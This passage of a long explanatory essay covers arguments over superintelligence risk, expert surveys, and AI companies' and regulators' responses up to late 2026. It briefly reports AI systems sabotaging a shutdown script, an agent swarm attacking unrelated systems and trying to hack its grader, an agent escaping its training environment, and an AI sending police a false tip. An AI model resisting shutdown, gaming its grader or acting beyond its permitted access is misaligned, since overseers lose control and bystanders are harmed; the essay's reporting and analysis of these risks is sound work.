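Zuckerberg, Ng, Schmidt and Atkinson made three claims that need different evidence: that superintelligence is far off, that it would not be dangerous, and that warnings about it lead to deaths by slowing useful AI. Ng relied mainly on the first claim, and Zuckerberg and Atkinson on the third. Schmidt made some use of all three. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Muehlhauser, for example, wrote for the World Economic Forum that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but he still favoured early work on the danger.

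### What researchers asked the experts

Both sides said that the experts agreed with them, and both had surveys to cite. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the AAAI, the main professional association for AI researchers (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 2019). A few months later Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Grace repeated the survey with a larger team in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results.

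| Survey | Replies | What the researchers asked about | Answer on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | Machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human | Even chance by 2040 |
| Etzioni, 2016 (AI Impacts) | 80 of 193 | Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense | Within 10 years 0%; 10–25 years 7.5%; later 67.5%; never 25% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | Machines that do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Even chance in 45 years (tasks) or 122 years (occupations) |
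| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 | The same | Even chance in 24 years (tasks) or 93 years (occupations) |

Müller and Bostrom also asked how good or bad the arrival of such machines would be for humanity. On average, respondents gave an 18% probability to existential catastrophe. The security company Sophos reported this under the headline *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), confusing a probability with a share of people. If all 170 respondents had answered 18%, the average would have been the same, but none of them would have believed that catastrophe was coming.

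The average also depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from people at two conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, including one for researchers committed to building human-level AI. Those two groups gave averages of 18% and 24%. Members of the Greek AI association gave 6%. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors replied, and their average was 8%, the figure that Muehlhauser quoted.

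Etzioni thought that Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people, and ran his own poll. *MIT Technology Review* published the results under the headline that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, although Etzioni had asked only when it would arrive. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted everyone who chose a later date as unworried, including Stuart Russell. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that nobody dismisses climate change because the worst of it is decades away, and that more than half of the most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher. They added that Etzioni's numbers could equally have produced the headline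 that 75% of experts consider superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but not for his reading of the poll.

The surveys by Grace and colleagues show how much the answers depend on wording. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents asked about occupations gave dates at least about 70 years later than those asked about tasks. A journalist in 2017 could truthfully have written that experts expected machines to outdo people at everything within 50 years, or that they expected this to take more than a century. The form of the question also mattered. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave answers that implied 17 years, while those asked for the chance for particular years gave answers that implied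 34.

Both sides can quote the same survey respondents on the danger. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The median estimate was 5%, as in 2016. Of those asked about other people's fears, 55% attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 54% of those who read Russell's argument that a machine will do what you ask and not what you want called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

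Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. Grace and colleagues had tried several wordings, and all produced medians of 5% or 10%, so no single phrase can explain the result. But every version mentioned extinction, and researchers who found the subject silly may have ignored the invitation to take part. Other forecasters were far less worried. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters (people with a strong record on shorter-range questions) gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%.

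Many of the experts surveyed thought a catastrophe was unlikely but too probable to ignore. The surveys therefore did not support the claim that experts were unconcerned, nor did they show that most expected disaster.

### Is superintelligence far off?

The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) described a general consensus that human-level AI was several decades away. That consensus has mostly gone. Its weakest part was Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years, which does not fit what AI did in 2026.

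Experts have underestimated how fast AI would progress, even in the near term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more by 2040, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved about a year after the survey. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three standard tests, which cover competition mathematics, exam questions and reading long texts.

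The evidence also counts against Schmidt's roadblock. AI now does part of the research at the companies that build it, and research includes deciding which problem to work on and noticing when an approach has failed. People still seem to lead most of this work, though, since Anthropic's figure for the share that Claude "leads" is 26%. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence against the roadblock because a person defined that problem, which fits Schmidt's description of what AI could do.

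Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast for the arrival of general human-level AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 among participants in its 2025 survey for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. They were self-selected and probably follow AI more closely and expect more from it than most researchers. Even so, 2030 and 2031 both fall well within the 25-year period, ending in 2041, that Etzioni treated as foreseeable.

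Some forecasts have instead overestimated how quickly AI would advance. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts a panel of experts with Musk, who had predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That did not happen on any ordinary reading, since people were still better than AI at plenty of work. Amodei's forecast of AI that is broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027" still has a year left.

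The Forecasting Research Institute also had trouble with wording when it surveyed its expert panel. It asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, in which it might write prize-worthy novels and outdo any human software engineer. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as a 23% chance of the rapid path. The two can differ widely, because a forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will see rapid progress whatever happens has given no probability for the progress itself. The institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers complained.

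Only a much narrower version of the claim is still defensible. A system that did every task better than people would have to do manual work such as fitting pipes, and robots are still behind people at such work. Progress could also stall, for instance if chips or electricity ran short. Someone can therefore still argue that such a system won't arrive until the 2040s. But superintelligence within a few years has become a serious possibility, and anyone planning on decades of warning now needs a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

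### Would it be dangerous?

Zuckerberg, Ng and Schmidt did not really argue that a superintelligence would be safe. The closest they came was Schmidt and Thrun's remark that no researcher wants to be part of a science-fiction dystopia. That is surely true, but it does little to answer the usual worry, which is that well-meaning builders will give a superintelligence the wrong goals.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and LeCun wrote in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that intelligence does not bring such a drive with it. Hawking had already answered this objection when a biologist raised it on Reddit. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means little. Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re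 Wrong* that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of short-term memory, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees, he argued, survive only because people let them.

Researchers can now test small parts of this on real systems. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown script. The set-up was artificial, and the model may have acted this way because its training rewarded finishing tasks, without any wish to survive. But Schmidt and Thrun expected research on interruption to prevent this kind of failure, and nine years after their article the research had not fully done so.

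Some evidence supports the view that the fears are premature. More than a billion people use AI, and it has not caused a catastrophe. Current models also usually grasp what a user means. But it is unknown how far this evidence applies to systems that surpass their makers, and some specialists have become more worried as such systems have come closer. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning language models, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His judgement is informed, but it is not proof. Still, nobody has a tested method for keeping a superintelligence under control, so there is very little basis for confidence that it would be safe.

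### Do the warnings cost lives?

Nuclear power is the best precedent for Zuckerberg and Atkinson's argument, because it shows that fear of a dangerous technology can kill people if it keeps a more dangerous one in use. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began to close its reactors early, and power stations burning coal and gas replaced much of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

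Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and Zuckerberg was right that AI can prevent some of them. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google's project, reported in 2025 that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If self-driving cars could eventually save 500,000 lives a year, delaying them by two years would mean a million more deaths.

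It is much harder to show that the warnings caused any such delay. The clearest setback for self-driving cars in the United States came in October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street and California suspended the company's permit. The regulators were reacting to the accident, not to Bostrom's arguments. Investment in AI grew enormously in the decade after ITIF gave its award. Some of the warnings led to more AI development, since fear of what Google might do with AI was one reason for founding OpenAI.

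Dafoe and Russell also denied that people who discuss the risks are ignoring the benefits. They wrote that an engineer who studies meltdowns is not against cheap electricity. In 2017 it was possible to slow work on superintelligence without slowing work on cars or medical scans, because these used separate, specialised systems. This is less true now, because the general models that might one day escape control also help with medical research. A pause would therefore delay more of the benefits than it would have in 2017, which makes Zuckerberg's argument stronger on this point.

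Whether a pause in AI development would be worth the lives lost depends on how great the danger is. Suppose a one-year pause led to a million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed put the total risk at hundreds of times that figure, though a pause would remove only part of it, and perhaps none if other countries carried on. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that deaths from slowing AI were "a form of murder". He could reach that conclusion only by treating the risk as practically zero or a pause as useless.

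Researchers seem to have become more supportive of slowing AI development. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and some 35% chose slower while 39% chose faster. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions were different, so the size of the change is uncertain.

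### The reply in 2025 and 2026

Zuckerberg now wants to build superintelligence. In June 2025 his company, now called Meta, set up a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later he published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. He wanted to give everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. In 2017 he had talked about danger only as something common to every technology. He was just as optimistic in the letter, but he also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download.

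David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. In those narratives, he wrote, one model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the leading models were close in capability. That was a fair description at the time, and it is evidence against the fastest versions of an intelligence explosion. It reveals little about whether any of these models could be controlled if they all became much more capable.

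Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has become the best-known opponent of the warnings. At a technology fair in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang thought companies should develop AI in the open if they wanted it to be safe.

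Huang went further on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026. He said that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, and that they were scaring others away from the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. This extends Atkinson's 2016 argument by including safety among the things that the warnings delay. Huang has a point about ordinary reliability, since newer models make fewer simple mistakes. But progress in general does not guarantee safety, because a more capable system that still had the wrong goals would be more dangerous.

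Huang also said that a "God AI" might arrive one day, but on a biblical or galactic timescale. He meant a system with a supreme command of everything from human language to proteins and physics. That is a higher standard than Bostrom's, since an AI could greatly outperform people in nearly every field and still fall well short of Huang's. His remark about frightened investors came less than three months after Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

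## AI company heads who warn of disaster while building the technology

Anthropic rejected Huang's account of Amodei's views, but Huang had noticed that Amodei runs a company that builds AI while saying it could cause a catastrophe. This puzzles many people. Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all been in the same position. Their usual explanation is that somebody will build powerful AI whatever they do, so it had better be built by people who are afraid of it.

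Altman put this most plainly in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Because the email was private, it is better evidence of his views than a speech would be, though he was writing to a possible funder who already worried about Google.

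### The case for building it anyway

The argument assumes that one company cannot prevent powerful AI by declining to build it. Amodei defended this assumption in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it almost as fast, and that authoritarian states would continue even if every democracy stopped.

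The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Both have a point. Several companies have built similarly capable models within months of one another, so no single company could stop progress by quitting. But the best models need billions of dollars and chips from a handful of factories, which makes them much easier for governments to control than most software. A company may therefore be excused for continuing because others would build AI anyway, but this doesn't show that governments have to let it continue.

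People who doubt that governments could do much usually point to China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. If so, American companies would lose less of their lead by slowing down, though Chinese companies that were catching up could still overtake them eventually.

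The company heads also believe they can influence the industry only from near the front. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Amodei calls his version a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how it is supposed to work. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

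Some outside evidence supports this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. However, the British government had been pressing AI companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

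Finally, they argue that safety research needs strong models to study. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act in the world, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He exaggerates, because work on weak systems can carry over to stronger ones. In 2017 he and Paul Christiano were among the researchers who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better, and the same method later helped to turn language models into usable assistants. But nobody could have studied models' attempts to deceive their testers before models were able to make them.

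This last argument supports having access to strong models, but it does not by itself justify building stronger ones, and people who use it do not always mention this limit. Amodei himself now calls the current models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research, and uses that as an argument for slowing down.

### Does a careful company make the race faster?

The main objection is that every careful company that joins the race speeds it up by hiring researchers, raising money, publishing ideas and giving its rivals a reason to hurry. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI because he trusted neither OpenAI nor Google. AI is probably advancing faster with four such companies than it would with one.

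Whether a careful company lowers the risk by joining the race depends on its chance of winning, how much it speeds up the race, and whether its rivals copy its precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds the first very powerful AI and 10% if a careful one does. With only careless companies in the race, the risk is 20%. If a careful company joins and has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the risk falls to about 17%. But if its arrival makes everyone rush, and this raises both risks by a fifth, to 24% and 12%, the total is back at 20%. If its rivals copied some of its precautions, it could speed up the race more than this before the total rose above 20%. Nobody knows the real numbers, which is one reason well-informed people still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

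Amodei accepts part of the objection. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has surely made mistakes in handling this. But he says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. In 2022, for example, it had a working chatbot and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google rushed out a competitor within months. The episode shows that a company can hold back but may gain little by doing so alone.

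A company can also become less careful after it starts developing AI, because each generation of models requires more money and its investors expect a return. OpenAI's history is the obvious test of this claim.

### Altman's blog posts and the founding of OpenAI

Altman published two blog posts on machine intelligence in February and March 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the first, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He also recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

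In the second post he asked governments to regulate AI. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. After some checkpoint, companies might have to work only on computers with no outside connection, and a person might have to approve each round of a system's self-improvement. He hoped that regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", but he did not explain how a regulator would tell them apart.

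By December Altman and Musk were co-chairs of a new laboratory, OpenAI. In its founding statement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, or how much damage it could do. They wanted there to be a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest when such AI came within reach. They did not mention extinction or regulation. Their safeguard was OpenAI's non-profit status, which would leave it "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI would also encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world.

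This arrangement lasted a little over three years. The founders decided in 2017 that they would need far more money than donors were likely to give, and then fell out over who should control a profit-making version. Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021.

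OpenAI's 2018 charter made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with good values that came close to building human-level AI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Amodei has since forecast such AI on about that timescale, and OpenAI has kept competing. OpenAI can say that it was just as close itself, so a promise like this is hard to break when several companies are equally close.

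### The pause letter, xAI and the extinction statement

In a letter published on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed the letter, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. Altman said in April that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. No laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter.

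Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date of the letter. He announced the company in July, and said in a live Twitter discussion that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. Altman had reasoned similarly in 2015, and OpenAI was now one of Musk's competitors. Musk's safety plan was to build an AI as curious as possible about the universe. He expected it to keep people around because they are more interesting than empty planets. But an AI could find people interesting and still treat them badly, as scientists have often treated laboratory animals.

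The timing suggests that Musk turned to building AI before he had given up on a pause. He may have sincerely wanted the pause while preparing for it to fail. Whatever his reasons, his competitors would have lost more from six months of inactivity than a company with no model would.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed this time, though unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask their companies to do anything. Gates, Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever also signed. Musk was not among the signatories when the statement appeared, and LeCun rejected its message.

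### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

Altman was more specific when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license work on AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, with independent experts auditing the results. He suggested sparing smaller companies and open-source projects from the heaviest rules. OpenAI would have needed a licence under his plan.

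On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how to win the AI race. The chair, Ted Cruz, asked about requiring developers to get government approval before releasing their models, and Altman said that would be "disastrous". He wanted a single federal framework with a "light touch", and said he found it hard to see how a company could comply with 50 sets of state rules.

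The two appearances can be reconciled, since the licence Altman proposed in 2023 was for systems well beyond those on the market, and Cruz was asking about a general approval process like one he associated with Europe. But OpenAI's models had become much more capable in those two years, and so were closer to any sensible threshold, while Altman was asking for less regulation. The change had started by August 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. Musk supported the bill, Amodei had mixed feelings about it, and the governor vetoed it.

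Altman has since expanded his requests again. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January to map the risks of AI and start on a plan to defeat them. He wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself (quoted by the computing engineer Lockwood). Yet his policy requests were modest. He wanted more disclosure from companies, light rules for small firms, and a search for evidence of danger honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger" (quoted in Lawfare). He considered a substantial slowdown untenable, though he thought that denying chips to autocracies might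 give democracies time to be a little more careful. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings.

By June Amodei wanted binding law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that he had favoured transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary policies that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of the effort to things that turn out not to matter, while missing some of the largest dangers. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws showed that AI had become a danger to banks and infrastructure.

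Amodei modelled his proposed regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers and with protection against political favouritism. Amodei added that stricter rules might be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

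According to The Decoder, the legislative proposal that Anthropic published with the essay would require developers to issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not pick the most lenient one. An evaluator chosen and paid by the company it examines has a conflict of interest, as credit-rating agencies did before the financial crisis of 2008, when banks paid them to rate mortgage bonds.

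The proposals would bind Anthropic only if Congress passed them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described them as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic promised money to promote them.

### The September call for a slowdown

In a July 2026 letter, written before their bosses asked for a slowdown, staff at the leading AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The think tank IFP counts more than 1,300 signatures and summarises the letter as claiming that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this was dangerous, and that governments should have the option of pacing it. According to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Amodei and several of his co-founders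 signed the letter, and Anthropic endorsed it.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Eight months earlier, he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. One reason he gave for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build AI. The other was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its work. The incident also involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers.

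The damage was small. Amodei said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast is unusually specific, and readers will be able to judge it by September 2027.

Under his plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could progress unchecked, and governments would help where competition law prevented this. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

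Anthropic's only binding commitment was to admit outside evaluators. That was still a real concession, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, treated it and the slowdown as the main news of the essay. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators inside the company can look for what the reports leave out, but they cannot order anyone to stop training a model.

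Karpf notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay. Hassabis also backed the call. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His question applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere, because a slowdown designed by the leading companies would probably suit them better than one designed by someone else.

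### Amodei's proposals of November

Amodei published the second part of the essay on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely.

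Anthropic's CEO outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a way to pace the most advanced AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. His position on state rules differs sharply from what Altman told the Senate in 2025.

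The newest idea is a speed limit, which would require a company that trained a model that advanced the frontier to wait before using it to make the next one more capable. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, though Amodei said the company might lengthen it over time.

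If a new frontier model arrived every 90 days, a 14-day wait would take up about 16% of the time between models, and a 60-day wait would take up two-thirds. These figures overstate the slowdown, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. Anthropic's 14-day version would therefore slow development only slightly. Its main use may be to give staff two weeks to examine a model before using it to help develop the next one.

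Anthropic gave up more with its other steps. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security during that time, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full use of one model inside the company. Competitors and evaluators can observe these actions, which makes them better evidence of Amodei's priorities than another essay would be. But Anthropic chose all of them and could reverse them without breaking any law.

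In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### The limits proposed by Altman and Brockman

Altman and Brockman published their own plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. They described human control as "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. They proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

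They suggested measuring the limit in perplexity, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) had reported a week earlier as a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the typical probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5.

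Perplexity is easy to calculate and works for models of very different sizes, but it is an odd measure for limits that are supposed to be relative to people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, though their general ability was far below that of humans. Perplexity scores can therefore rank models, but they cannot show how far any model is above or below a person. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the actual worry but much harder to quantify.

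Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh if the companies go on to fill in the gaps, but it is accurate about OpenAI so far, which has not committed to any number or date. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but OpenAI would currently decide for itself whether humanity was about to lose that control. Similarly, Amodei promised to stop if he concluded that safe AI was impossible, but he would make that judgment himself.

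OpenAI did pause the training and testing of its most capable models once, in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman used the episode to argue, as Musk had in 2017, that careful companies need common rules to avoid falling behind.

Washington has so far mostly left the companies to write those rules. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a voluntary framework, approved by President Trump, in which the companies regulate themselves and perhaps one another. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and had interfered with government websites, the White House took a firmer position. It announced that companies now had to report such incidents and repair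 the harm, and that this was "not optional".

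## The view that AI's gains will reach everyone through growth and cheap goods

An AI that people fully control could still leave most of them poor. Hawking raised this possibility in October 2015, in the same Reddit session in which he discussed superintelligence. Asked whether automation would cause mass unemployment or whether people would always find more work, he replied that if machines came to produce everything people need, the outcome would depend on who received it. In the text that Tegmark reprinted, he said that everyone could enjoy "a life of luxurious leisure" if people shared the wealth, but that most could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

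Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), replied on Twitter. He mocked Hawking for repeating the claim that machines reduce jobs, which he said had made people look silly for hundreds of years, and suggested that someone buy Hawking an introductory economics textbook. CNN Money sided with Hawking when it reported the exchange, partly because the median American income was about the same as in 1995. But median household income then rose for several years and reached a record in 2019.

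Hawking assumed a world in which machines make everything and asked who would get the output. He did not claim that machines reduce jobs. At present, owners share income with workers because they need workers' labor. If they stopped needing it, the money would stay with the owners unless governments took some of it, and rich owners have the means to resist that. Andreessen rejected Hawking's assumption. He thought there would always be work for people. If he was right, wages would keep spreading the gains, and the owners' political influence would matter much less.

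The two men were closer on policy than their exchange suggests. In a series of tweets the year before, Andreessen (2014) had called for "a vigorous social safety net", which he expected growth to make easily affordable. The programmer Alex Payne replied in an open letter, *Dear Marc Andreessen*, that technology would not provide a safety net unless people collectively chose to pay for one. Andreessen later became more hostile to at least one form of support, writing in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that a universal basic income "would turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

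### How cheaper production could raise everyone's income

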